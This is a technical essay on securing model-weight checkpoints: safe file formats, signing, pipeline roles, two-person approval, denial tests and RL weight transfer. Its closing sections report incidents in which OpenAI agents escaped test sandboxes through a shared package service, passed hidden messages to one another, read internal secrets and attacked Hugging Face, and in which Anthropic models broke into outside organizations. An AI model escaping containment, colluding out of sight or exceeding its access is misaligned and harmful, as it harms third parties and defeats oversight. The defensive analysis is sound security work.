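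This is why a file that returns from evaluation to training is dangerous. Suppose an intruder in the evaluation account rewrites a checkpoint and a training job later loads it, perhaps to continue from the version with the best score. The intruder's code then runs in the training account and can read whatever the job can read, which may be all 200 checkpoints. The evaluation account needs no permission on the training bucket, because the training job fetches the file itself. Biba's rule against reading less trusted data is meant to prevent this kind of harm.

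The training job should load its own copy of a checkpoint rather than one returned from the evaluation account. A signature from that account wouldn't make a returned checkpoint safe, because an intruder who controls the account could probably sign a tampered one. Evaluation can send back scores and the digest of the checkpoint they belong to, in a plain format that holds only text and numbers.

PyTorch has a restricted loading mode, "weights_only", meant to accept only the instructions needed to rebuild plain data. According to the advisory in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*, PyTorch's documentation treated this mode as safe until the security researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a malicious file could still run commands through it. OSV, a public database of software flaws, rates the problem 9.3 out of 10 in its entry *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as vulnerable. Version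 2.6.0 fixed it.

The same mode failed again nine months later. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes a second flaw, also found by Zhou, that lets a malicious checkpoint corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0. As of January 30, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw, according to its assessment in GCVE (2026). But updates spread slowly. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch package in the current stable release of the Debian operating system as vulnerable. That package was version 2.6.0, which had fixed the first flaw.

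Two such flaws in a year are a good reason to stop using pickle for files that cross an account boundary. Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, contains no instructions. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes a header of at most 100 megabytes, which lists the name, type and shape of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. Safetensors is the default format on Hugging Face's site. It moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and its developers are working with the PyTorch team on its potential use for saving models in PyTorch itself. The optimizer's running averages are also blocks of numbers, so the format can hold most of a training checkpoint.

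The safetensors format has no instruction for calling a function, but a bug in the software that reads the header could still cause problems, and the format doesn't protect against altered weights. Other files in the folder also need attention, because some models come with Python files that define their architecture, and serving software may run them if its settings allow it.

CoSAI suggests that a receiver's policy can reject pickle files even when their signatures are valid. That seems right for both serving and training. Scanning files for malicious code is a weaker substitute, and F5 Labs researchers quoted by Help Net Security warn against treating it as a guarantee. A developer that has to convert an old pickle checkpoint should do so on a machine with no network access and permission to access only that file, because the conversion has to load it.

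### Adoption in 2026

Companies that have announced OMS signatures mostly use them for models that outsiders can download. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models, but in April 2026 it still called the feature experimental and warned of possible incompatible changes. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signs each model under the uploader's identity during upload to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

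The signing software is still young. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes the April 2025 version as the project's first stable release. But Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still the latest version in May 2026, is labelled "alpha", meaning early test software. A developer who builds it into a release process should pin the version and test each update.

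In their October 2026 paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", that is, to confirm where a model came from before testing what it does. They point out that behavioral testing cannot identify a file. They also tell companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk, which suggests that most models come without signatures.

Much less is public about how frontier developers protect checkpoints inside their own accounts. An Anthropic employee co-chairs CoSAI's technical steering committee, and Mihai Maruseac, who led the OMS work while at Google, had moved to OpenAI by July 2026, according to OpenSSF. Neither fact shows that the two companies sign their internal checkpoints. Either company could do so without waiting for others to adopt the format, because it controls both the job that signs and the machines that verify.

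## Pipeline roles, approvals and one promotion step by step

Most developers use a pipeline to deliver checkpoints to the serving account, which can reject any checkpoint whose signature doesn't match. A pipeline is a chain of automated jobs that convert the files, copy them across and load them onto the serving machines. Each job acts through a pipeline role, a machine identity with its own permissions in one or more accounts. An intruder who controls a job can do anything the role's permissions allow.

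### Why one job ends up with every permission

Promoting a checkpoint requires permissions in several accounts to read the training bucket, use the training account's encryption key, write to the transit account, update a registry and start a deployment in the serving account. The quickest way to grant these is to create a single role that every account trusts. That role's permissions then tend to grow, because people quickly add any missing permission that blocks a release but rarely look for unnecessary ones, which cause no errors.

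Such a role gives an intruder an easier way to reach the training weights than attacking the storage directly. A careful developer lets very few people read the training bucket, but dozens of engineers may be able to change something the pipeline job runs, such as a script, a setting or an outside package it downloads. An intruder who can make one of those changes can read the bucket through the job, and the bucket's log won't look odd because it shows the usual role reading checkpoints.

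*CodeBreach*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz on a weakness in Amazon's own pipelines, explains that pipelines attract attackers because they are complex and easy to misconfigure, often run code from outsiders, and hold powerful credentials. A promotion pipeline doesn't need to run outsiders' code, but developers often build it on the same system that tests everyone's code changes, which exposes it to the same risk.

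### Dividing the role

The alternative is to use separate roles for reading, staging and deploying. In the earlier example, with 200 checkpoints in the training bucket, the difference looks like this:

| Role | What it needs | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| One role for everything | Access to every account | Read all 200 checkpoints and deploy any of them |
| Reading role | Read one release, write it to transit | Steal that release, or send a wrong file |
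| Staging role | List and delete files in transit | Delay a release by deleting it |
| Deployment role | Read transit, write to serving | Steal that release, or change what customers get |

The deployment role is still dangerous, because it decides what the serving machines load. The machines should therefore check signatures themselves before loading.

Splitting the pipeline role achieves little if one of the new roles can assume another, or if one job can start the next and set its instructions. It's safer for each job to leave its files in a location that the next job checks. The jobs also need separate code repositories, because if a single file defines all of them, anyone who can edit that file controls every role.

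### Credentials issued on proof of identity

Older pipelines store a permanent key in their settings, and anyone who copies the key can use it until somebody cancels it. OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another, makes the stored key unnecessary. A job on GitHub, which hosts code and runs jobs for its customers, can get AWS credentials in this way:

1. GitHub gives the job a signed token that states which repository it belongs to, and which branch or deployment environment it is running for.
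2. The job sends the token to AWS and names the role it wants.
3. AWS checks GitHub's signature and compares the token with a condition in the role's trust policy.
4. If they match, AWS issues credentials that expire, by default after an hour.

GitHub signs tokens for all its customers' jobs, so the signature alone doesn't identify the promotion job. Only the condition does that, and developers often write it too loosely:

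| Condition in the trust policy | Jobs that can get the credentials |
|---|---|
| Any repository of the company | Every job in the company, including an intern's test project |
| The promotion repository, any branch | Every job there, including one on a branch created this morning |
| The promotion repository, "release" environment | Jobs that satisfy that environment's rules |

A GitHub environment is a label for a deployment target. A repository's administrators can require a particular branch or a reviewer's approval before a job may use it. Reviewer approval is the better protection, but it depends on how well those administrators are controlled. If one administrator can remove the requirement alone, an attacker needs only one stolen login to get the job's credentials.

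Expiry protects well against a credential that leaks, for example into a log that somebody reads the next day. It protects much less against an intruder who controls the job, because the job can request a new credential whenever it runs. One hour is enough to copy about 22 of the 200 checkpoints if the role can read them.

Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes a 2025 break-in at a cryptocurrency organization by a group that Google links to North Korea with moderate confidence. The group obtained the token of a highly privileged pipeline identity and used it to plant a backdoor, so its access no longer depended on the token staying valid. It eventually stole several million dollars.

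### Pipeline compromises in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have exploited each of these weaknesses, or researchers have shown that they could.

Wiz found the case closest to a loose trust condition. In CodeBuild, Amazon's build service, a project can list the account numbers of the GitHub users allowed to start a build. Four of Amazon's public repositories had such a list, but CodeBuild treated it as a pattern that didn't require an exact match, so any account whose longer number contained an approved number also passed. The mistake resembles the missing slash that makes "step-1000\*" cover step 10,000.

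Wiz used the gap to take administrator control of one of the repositories, the JavaScript toolkit for AWS. By Wiz's count, 66 percent of cloud environments contain that toolkit, and the AWS console uses it too. Wiz reported the problem on August 25, 2025, Amazon corrected the filters two days later, and Wiz published its findings on January 15, 2026. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) says that nobody else had exploited the gap and that no customer was affected. It attributes the problem to the settings of those four projects rather than to the service. News of a "CodeBuild flaw" is therefore slightly misleading, because a developer can make the same mistake on a service that works correctly.

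In March 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a free add-on that runs inside GitHub jobs and tells them which files have changed. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to FortiGuard Labs' *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*. The altered version exposed secrets that the jobs held, including access keys, GitHub tokens and private encryption keys. Nothing separated the outside code from the job's credentials, so every repository that used the add-on was trusting whoever controlled it with those credentials. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), told users to check every run between March 12 and midday on March 15. CISA thinks the attackers may have got in through another add-on, reviewdog, which was compromised for under two hours on March 11.

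A year later, the same weakness gave attackers a key to several accounts. Trivy is a free program that scans software for security problems, and many pipelines run it automatically. On March 19, 2026, attackers published a malicious version. OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* reports that they also moved 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on, so jobs set to use an old, trusted version ran malicious code instead. That same day, they used Trivy to obtain an AWS key belonging to the European Commission. According to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, the key had management rights over other Commission accounts.

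The Commission's security team received alerts on March 24, and the Commission revoked the access the next day. By then the attackers had about 340 GB of data from a web hosting platform with 71 affected clients, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) quotes CERT-EU as finding no sign that they had moved into the other accounts. However, the account boundaries would have done little to stop attackers with those management rights.

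In the 2025 breach that Google describes in most detail, an intruder used a legitimate temporary credential for a role that had too many permissions. Malicious code in a development tool called Nx stole a company employee's GitHub token. The intruder, whom Google tracks as UNC6426, used the token to reach the company's pipeline and obtained AWS credentials through the OIDC trust. The pipeline's role could create other roles because it was meant for setting up cloud infrastructure, and the intruder used it to create an administrator role. They copied files from the company's S3 buckets and deleted production systems. The intruder went from the stolen token to full control in less than 72 hours.

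These victims lost source code, website data and ordinary business files, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often AI developers' pipelines fail. But they make some precautions for a promotion pipeline easy to choose. The pipeline should either run no outside add-ons or pin each one to an exact digest rather than a version label, which the add-on's owner can move. Its roles shouldn't be able to create roles or change permissions.

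The last rule is hard to follow because somebody has to set up the accounts, and many companies do that through a pipeline too. If one infrastructure pipeline manages permissions in training, transit and serving, its role is effectively the single broad role again. Google advises letting a deployment role update existing infrastructure but not create new infrastructure. On AWS this restricts the role less than it seems to, because an update can also add a role. A better option, also suggested by Google, is to remove the permanent right to create roles and grant it for a limited time after a second person approves.

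### Approval by two people

For protected weights, the draft SL5 standard requires two people to make decisions such as which checkpoint the pipeline may carry because, as Thiergart and colleagues argue, private companies can't vet staff well enough to rely on one person when the adversary is a capable state. The draft also calls for software to enforce the rule, either by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone, or through a system that doesn't act until both approve. The underlying NIST control suggests rotating the duty, which makes it harder for two people to arrange a theft.

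The draft standard forbids any connection between an SL5 network and the outside world, so it covers models that a developer runs internally. Adding two-person approval to a public service therefore doesn't make it SL5, but the practice is still worth adopting because it is easy to implement compared with the rest of the standard.

The approval should apply to exact files. Each approver *i* signs

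*A*ᵢ = Sign(*k*ᵢ, *R* ‖ *environment* ‖ *t*)

where *k*ᵢ is that person's private key, *R* is the overall digest of the files that will run, and *t* is the time at which the approval expires. An approval of "version 12" would leave room to change what version 12 means. An approval of *R* becomes useless if a single byte changes, and naming the environment stops someone from reusing an approval for internal testing to release a model to customers.

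The approvers also need a trustworthy way to see *R*. If the pipeline displays one digest but submits another for signing, they approve something they never saw. The evaluation account can publish the digest of the version it tested, and each approver can compare it on their own machine with the digest they are about to sign.

If an intruder has a 2 percent chance of taking over any one approver's account in a year, the chance of taking over two particular accounts is 0.04 percent, but only if the break-ins are independent. They often won't be, because the same administrators manage both approvers' laptops and both approvers use the same login system. Keeping the approval keys on separate hardware devices that require a touch helps, since an intruder who controls a laptop still can't touch the device. The person who requests a promotion shouldn't count as one of the two approvers.

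### One promotion from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to release a 2 TB checkpoint, compressed to 0.5 TB for serving, through a transit account.

1. **Save.** The training job writes the checkpoint to its own folder in the training bucket, and the developer signs its digests.
2. **Convert.** A separate job verifies that signature, compresses the weights and writes the result to a release bucket in the training account. It records the digests of its input and output.
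3. **Sign.** After evaluation has tested the compressed version, the signing account compares evaluation's digests with those from the conversion job. If they match, it signs them.
4. **Approve.** Two people sign *R* for the public serving environment.
5. **Copy in.** A small grant program in the training account checks both approvals and gives the reading role permission to read this one release and write it to transit. The permission ends after 15 minutes, and so does the credential. Copying 0.5 TB takes 40 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and about 7 minutes at 10.
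6. **Close the training side.** The grant program deletes the permission and tries a read with the reading role, which must fail. The transit bucket may still admit that role, but AWS requires both accounts to allow such access, so the role can no longer write there.
7. **Collect and verify.** The deployment role copies the files from transit into serving's quarantine bucket. It checks the signatures, the approvals and every digest, and then copies the files to the production bucket.
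8. **Delete.** The staging role deletes every version of the files in transit, along with any pieces of interrupted uploads, which an ordinary file listing doesn't show.
9. **Register.** The deployment role creates an entry in serving's own registry, with *R*, the names of the approvers and the address of the production copy.

The table shows the permissions in use at each step:

| Step | Who acts | Can read | Can write |
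|---|---|---|---|
| Save | Training job | Its own run's checkpoints | Its own folder in the training bucket |
| Convert | Conversion job in training | The chosen checkpoint | Release bucket in training |
| Sign | Signing account | Digests | Signature |
| Approve | Two people | Digests and test results | Their own approvals |
| Copy in | Reading role, for 15 minutes | This release in the release bucket | This release's folder in transit |
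| Close | Grant program in training | Approvals, the reading role's permissions | The reading role's permissions |
| Collect and verify | Deployment role in serving | Transit and quarantine buckets | Quarantine and production buckets |
| Delete | Staging role in transit | File names in transit | Deletions in transit |
| Register | Deployment role in serving | Production bucket | Serving's registry |

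No role in serving can read or write anything in training at any step, and no role in training can write to serving. An intruder in the transit account could access only one compressed model, which stays there for a few minutes and which the developer has already approved for release.

The grant program is the most sensitive part because it can change another role's permissions. AWS lets an administrator set a permissions boundary on a role, which limits what its other policies can allow. If the reading role's boundary covers only the release and transit buckets, an intruder who takes over the grant program still can't use the role to read the other 199 checkpoints. The grant program must not be able to change this boundary. The conversion job needs similar care because it reads from the training bucket.

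At 100 gigabits per second, the three copies take about two minutes in total. Verifying 0.5 TB in a single stream takes about four more minutes. Testing and waiting for people take up nearly all the remaining time.

### An urgent rollback

Suppose the new model starts giving customers dangerous answers at three in the morning. The previous version is still in serving's production bucket, and two people approved it a month ago, so one on-duty operator can switch the machines back to it without a new approval or access to training.

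If the previous version has the same fault, the developer needs an older one, which requires a new promotion and two available approvers. In its text on dual authorization, NIST warns organizations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when public safety requires an immediate response. A sensible rule is to let one person stop a model, since taking the service offline is expensive but doesn't move any weights, and to require two people to start a model that isn't on the current list.

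Some companies keep an emergency role that can bypass the normal process. Such a role is easy to justify and then forget, and it usually combines the permissions that the developer has just split among separate roles. If the developer needs one, it should work only inside the serving account.

A rollback tool can also let people bypass approval. Barking Iguana's *Governed Model Promotion on SageMaker* (2028), an AI-assisted tutorial that carries a future date, rolls back by calling the deployment program directly with the older version's name and the word "Approved". The program checks for that word in the request instead of looking up the version's status. Unless SageMaker refuses the version at a later stage, anyone who can call the program can deploy an unapproved model by including "Approved" in the request. A rollback tool should look up the version's approval status before deploying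 it.

### A failed verification

If the deployment role finds that one file's digest is wrong, it should leave the files in quarantine, raise an alarm and let the machines continue with the current version. An interrupted or faulty transfer is the most likely cause, but the developer shouldn't assume that.

Comparing digests shows where the change happened. If the transit copy is correct, the deployment role can fetch it again. If the transit copy is wrong but the release bucket's copy is correct, the developer repeats the copy from training with a new 15-minute credential. The approvals still apply because they name *R*, which hasn't changed. If the release bucket's copy is wrong too, someone or something has altered it since signing, and the promotion should stop.

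An engineer under pressure may ask for temporary read access to the training bucket to compare the two copies directly. Granting it would open the path that the procedure exists to prevent. The training account can instead send its list of digests, which is small even for a few hundred files.

### Ten regions at once

When a developer launches in ten regions, it's better to promote the release across the boundary once and then have the regions copy it from serving's production bucket, for example with the replication rules that suit copies of released models. Ten separate promotions would open the reading role ten times and put up to ten copies in the transit account. The ten regional copies total 5 TB, which takes just under seven minutes to transfer if they all share one 100-gigabit connection.

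Each region verifies the files before loading them. If a region's copy fails, the region fetches it again from production, never from training. The approval should name all ten environments so that nobody can use it to send the model anywhere else.

Regions at another cloud provider are harder to handle because AWS roles don't automatically exist there. The other provider's machines can use the same exchange of a signed token for a short-lived credential, instead of the permanent AWS key that engineers may be tempted to create. The credential should give access only to the production bucket.

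### Does this slow releases?

This procedure adds people and steps to something a single command used to do, and developers can fairly object to that. For planned releases, though, the added work is small. If two approvers each spend 20 minutes on a release, twelve releases a year take eight hours of staff time. Minutes matter more in a rollback, but most rollbacks can skip this procedure if earlier approved versions are kept in serving.

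The objection is stronger for a developer that releases many variants. With 20 new versions a day, two approvers would spend a combined 13 hours or more on daily reviews, and they would soon approve everything without checking it. One approval can cover a batch of related versions if it lists all their digests. A developer that still can't review that many versions carefully is probably better off releasing fewer.

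### Finding what was left open

The procedure removes the permissions it creates, but engineers will have granted others outside it, perhaps during an outage or before the procedure existed. If every grant between accounts has an expiry date, many of these will expire automatically. Grants on AWS encryption keys are an exception, and the developer has to list and remove them individually. Each grant should also record which promotion it belongs to.

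A daily job can then compare the permissions that exist with the ones current promotions need:

*L* = *G* \ *P*

Any grant between the accounts that current promotions don't require needs either a documented reason or removal. Between promotions, this applies to every grant. A complete list of grants includes bucket policies, key policies and key grants, the trust policies of roles, shared registries and image repositories, replication rules, transfer jobs, and the conditions that admit pipeline jobs from GitHub.

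The Trivy attack shows the danger of an incomplete list. Attackers obtained a privileged token in late February 2026. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, later found that it had missed some, which left the attackers with access that they used on March 19. According to OSV, the team also hadn't revoked all the old credentials at once, so the attackers could have used a valid one to steal the replacements. After a suspected break-in, a developer should therefore revoke every old credential before issuing new ones, even though this stops releases for a while.

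Comparing lists finds only the permissions that someone thought to include. A denial test instead has a program running under the serving role try to read the training bucket. The program should also try to list the bucket, write a file to it, decrypt with training's key and take on the reading role. Every attempt must fail. The draft SL5 standard includes a NIST control that calls for regular tests of whether data can get out, and lets each organization set the frequency.

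A test that serving can't read checkpoints has to request files that exist. If a role can't list a bucket, S3 returns the same error for a missing file as for one the role isn't allowed to read, so a test that requests a missing file will pass even if serving can read every real checkpoint. The developer should put a small harmless file in each checkpoint folder and have the test try to read those files. The same program also needs to run under a role that has access, where it must succeed, because otherwise a bug in the test could be mistaken for denied access. Every role in serving needs its own test, including the ones that engineers use only in emergencies.

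The chance of detecting an opening also depends on how often the test runs. A test that runs every *T* hours detects an opening that lasts *w* hours with probability *w*/*T*, up to a maximum of 1. If a grant is left open for two hours, a daily test has about an 8 percent chance of detecting it, and an hourly test always does.

Alerts catch some of what tests miss. Google says that a pipeline identity creating an administrator role, as happened in the UNC6426 breach, is unusual enough to justify an immediate high-priority alert. In a promotion pipeline, any job except the grant program should trigger one if it tries to change permissions.

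Besides reading storage directly, an intruder could get the weights through the pipeline, so the pipeline needs its own denial test. Staff can place a dummy checkpoint in the release bucket and request its promotion with one approval instead of two, then with two approvals for a different digest, then with two expired approvals. If the dummy reaches transit after any of these requests, an intruder could have had a real checkpoint delivered the same way.

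## Evaluation and reinforcement learning, where checkpoints move constantly

Two people can approve a monthly release, but reinforcement learning transfers checkpoints too often for anyone to approve each one. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training software adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. Machines called rollout workers run the current model to generate the attempts. Other machines, called trainers, compute the new weights and send them to the rollout workers after every update.

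Suppose the trainers send 2 TB 100 times a day, or about once every 14 minutes. A single copy of the model then receives 200 TB a day, an average of 18.5 gigabits per second. If 16 copies generate attempts in parallel, the total is 3.2 petabytes a day. If two approvers each spent 20 minutes on every update, they would need 67 hours of staff time a day, and they would have no test results to base a decision on. Watching the network for large transfers would also help little, because a thief's extra 2 TB would add less than 0.1 percent to the day's traffic.

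### How new weights reach the rollout workers

Developers want these transfers to be fast because expensive accelerators sit idle during them. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) reports that accelerators in one production system spent up to 27 percent of the running time waiting for weights. A 100-gigabit connection takes 160 seconds to carry 2 TB, so sending 16 copies one after another would take 43 minutes, three times the gap between updates.

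Engineers mainly use two methods. In a broadcast, the trainers send the same data to all rollout workers at once. In a peer-to-peer transfer, each rollout worker gets the parts it needs directly from a machine that has them. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a peer-to-peer method that uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card writes straight into another machine's memory. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that trains the Kimi models, offers both methods in a tool called *Checkpoint Engine*. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, propose sending only the weights that changed, and they list times for several other systems. These are the published times for one update of a model with roughly a trillion parameters:

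| System | Time per update | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Slime and Miles | 740 seconds | Hu and colleagues |
| Broadcast, Kimi-K2 | 53 seconds | LMSYS |
| Checkpoint Engine, Kimi-K2 on thousands of accelerators | About 20 seconds | Moonshot AI |
| AWex | At most 10 seconds | Hu and colleagues |
| Peer-to-peer, Kimi-K2 | 7.2 seconds | LMSYS |
| SparseRL-Sync, changes only | About 1 second | Hu and colleagues |

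The table is a poor ranking because the teams measured their own systems on different hardware, and Hu and colleagues copied the other systems' times from public documents. But even the slowest system finishes in about 12 minutes, which is too little time for a human review.

Peer-to-peer transfers can slow down as the number of copies grows. In several systems, including one from the AI company Prime Intellect, each rollout worker independently selects a sender to fetch weights from, and many select the same one. Jiang and colleagues found that, with 16 copies, the method in Miles, an open-source training framework, took 34 times as long as their own, which plans all the routes together.

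These methods leave the developer no obvious place to guard a checkpoint. Trainers and rollout workers divide the model differently, so a rollout worker may need a piece from every trainer, which requires many connections between the machines. An RDMA transfer goes from memory to memory, so no bucket policy applies to it and no storage log records it. The signatures that protect a release don't work well here either, because the software often reorders, packs or rounds the weights on the way, and the bytes the rollout worker receives then don't match any file the trainer could have signed.

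### Sending only what changed

Hu and colleagues compared the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model before and after each update. More than 99 percent of the weights in the trainers' 32-bit master copy changed, but most of the changes were too small to survive rounding to 16 bits, because bfloat16 loses a change of less than about 0.2 percent of a weight. As a result, about 99.4 percent of the weights in the 16-bit copy that rollout workers use stayed the same.

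For a model with one trillion parameters, 0.6 percent is 6 billion changed weights. If each change takes 4 bytes for its position and 2 for its new value, the update is 36 GB, about 55 times smaller than 2 TB. Hu and colleagues measured reductions of 32 to 54 times on models of 8 to 671 billion parameters, and of roughly 60 to 101 times after compression. At the compressed rates, 100 updates a day to a 2 TB model total 2 to 3.3 TB for each copy, instead of 200 TB. The rollout workers can rebuild the new weights exactly from these updates.

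Smaller updates make the theft of a full checkpoint easier to notice, because a transfer that large stands out again when it equals most of a day's normal traffic to one copy of the model. An intruder who steals only the updates also doesn't get a working model. But an intruder who already has a full checkpoint can keep it current by taking 20 to 33 GB per update. Small updates can also cross slow connections, so developers may put rollout workers in more data centers, each of which then holds the newest weights.

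*AReaL-DTE* (2026), which describes another system of this kind, reports that earlier work showed trainers can pass changes through shared storage or save them as a series of numbered checkpoints. A bucket that holds one full checkpoint and a day's changes contains 100 versions of the model in about 5 TB. The developer should therefore delete old changes quickly and give rollout workers read-only access to the bucket. Each file of changes should also carry signed digests of the weights it applies to and the weights it produces, so that a rollout worker can detect a missing or altered file.

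### One protected zone for trainers and rollout workers

There is no time to approve transfers and no single crossing point to guard, so the practical answer is to put trainers and rollout workers in one protected zone, such as the weight enclave in the draft SL5 standard. The developer then approves the machines that may join a run and the software that may distribute the weights. Any machine that joins gets the next update automatically, so anyone allowed to add a machine can in effect copy the model. Automated systems can replace broken machines from a fixed pool, but adding a machine from outside the pool should require two people.

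Workloads in a shared zone can still have different permissions. Rollout workers need the current weights, but not the optimizer state or the bucket with the run's earlier checkpoints. If their roles can't read that bucket, an intruder on a rollout worker doesn't get the developer's whole archive. The intruder still gets the newest model and any updates that arrive during the intrusion, which is a serious loss.

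The important boundary is then around the sandbox, an isolated machine or container where the model's actions run. When a model writes a program during a task, the rollout worker sends the text to the sandbox, which runs it and returns the output. The sandbox never needs the weights. Even a very long task of 100,000 tokens is usually less than a megabyte of text, so the connection can be slow and limited to plain text.

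Sandboxes run some of a developer's least trusted code, because nobody reads it before it runs. They should have no cloud role and no credential that works for another run, and they shouldn't be able to open connections into the zone. The text they send back is another return path into training, so the scoring program has to treat it as possibly hostile.

### Copying a checkpoint to evaluation or calling it in place

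A developer can test a model during training by copying each checkpoint into the evaluation account, or by running the model in the protected zone and letting evaluation send it prompts. For the earlier example of a run that saves 540 checkpoints, testing all of them gives this comparison:

| | Copy each checkpoint | Call the model in the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Data that crosses the boundary | About 1.1 petabytes of weights | Prompts and answers |
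| What an intruder in evaluation can take | Every checkpoint stored there, up to 540 | Answers, until the developer cancels the credential |
| Where the model runs | Evaluation's accelerators | The protected zone's accelerators |
| Tests that inspect or change the weights | Possible in evaluation | Possible only inside the zone |

Deleting each copy after testing it limits an intruder to one checkpoint at a time, but an intruder who stays long enough can still collect them all. Calling the model instead of copying its weights avoids this, and also ensures that programs the model writes during a test never run in an account that holds its weights.

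Calling the model has drawbacks too. The zone needs enough accelerators to serve the tests, and its serving software has to process text from a less trusted account. A flaw in that software could let an attacker break in through a prompt, so a small gateway should sit in front of it and accept only simple requests at a limited rate. An intruder could also save many answers and train an imitation on them, though it would probably be weaker than the original.

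Some tests need access to the weights. Researchers may want to inspect the model's activations, or train away its refusals to see what it could do without them. They can run these tests on machines inside the zone and take out only the results. That leaves few good reasons to copy intermediate checkpoints into an ordinary evaluation account, other than avoiding the work of setting up something better.

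### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

Sandboxes usually need a few outside services, such as a source of software packages, and several sandboxes tend to share them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a cybersecurity test through a shared package service and into Hugging Face's systems.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each test ran in its own container, which was supposed to be separate from the public internet and the company's internal infrastructure. The containers got their packages from an internal installation of Artifactory, so they didn't need to contact outside servers. OpenAI also intended to keep the AI agents apart from each other, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety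 organization.

Artifactory broke the agents' isolation both from the internet and from each other. It could fetch files from outside, and agents exploited flaws in it to get online. It also didn't keep its users' activity separate. METR found that the permissions an agent needs to install packages also let it leave messages for other agents. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

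Agents in training runs first left each other notes in Artifactory in May and used it to reach the internet on May 26. On June 26, agents in a test gained administrator rights over it. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on July 5, rebuilt it with fixes and resumed cyber tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again on July 8. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The design was also at fault, because the rebuilt service still connected the same kinds of sandbox to the same surroundings.

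At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production machines, gained administrator-level access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Their actions inside OpenAI matter more for checkpoints. On July 19, agents in tests broke out of Artifactory's container onto its host machine and gained full administrator control of a cluster. They took credentials belonging to the research environment's pipeline platform and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store for passwords and keys. OpenAI describes this as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face.

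OpenAI's report doesn't say whether any of those secrets opened checkpoint storage, or whether an agent read or copied any weights, and METR's investigation didn't cover the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says it later moved the affected models' checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them. These steps are weak evidence either way, because OpenAI may have feared that agents had reached the encryption keys or, just as plausibly, wanted to stop its own staff from running the models.

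The cleanup also shows how hard it is to keep track of copies. By July 23, OpenAI had reports that it had shut down all work with this family of models and locked down the weights. It then found another, low-traffic checkpoint from the family and shut it down on July 29. A developer with a current list of where every checkpoint is stored or running could find and shut down all the copies in an afternoon.

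Response time was also a problem. The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, the agents had read the secrets by 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behavior and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. That is much better, but if a path to the weights exists, an hour is still enough to copy 45 TB over a 100-gigabit connection, so the path itself must be removed.

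A sandbox's exposure therefore includes everything its shared services could reach if compromised. For checkpoints, the safest arrangement is a package service in its own account, with no permissions elsewhere and no access to the store that holds training credentials. Training and evaluation should each have a separate package service, which OpenAI's environment didn't provide. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the sandboxes' environment. It also requires virtual machines for untrusted code and is adding two independent layers of network control.

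An agent replaced a software image in Artifactory's cache with its own under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement, but referring to images by digest rather than by name is an easy way to guard against such substitutions.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organizations during tests going back to April. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, says the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The models' instructions said they were in an offline simulation.

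In this case, there was no network boundary for an agent to defeat. Each organization may have assumed that the other had cut the connection, and a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back. A denial test run from the sandbox before each evaluation would have caught this if it also tried to reach an outside address. When two organizations share the work, they have to name which one is responsible for that test.

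### The US guidance of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the title follows a recent executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

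Several recommendations reported by The Vanguard USA apply directly to sandboxes and checkpoints. Developers should give agents only the access their tasks need and, where possible, use single-use infrastructure, meaning machines they destroy after one task. Agents should reach only destinations on a strict allowlist, through a monitored gateway. Developers should pay particular attention to channels through which someone could copy a model's weights or run the model without monitoring.

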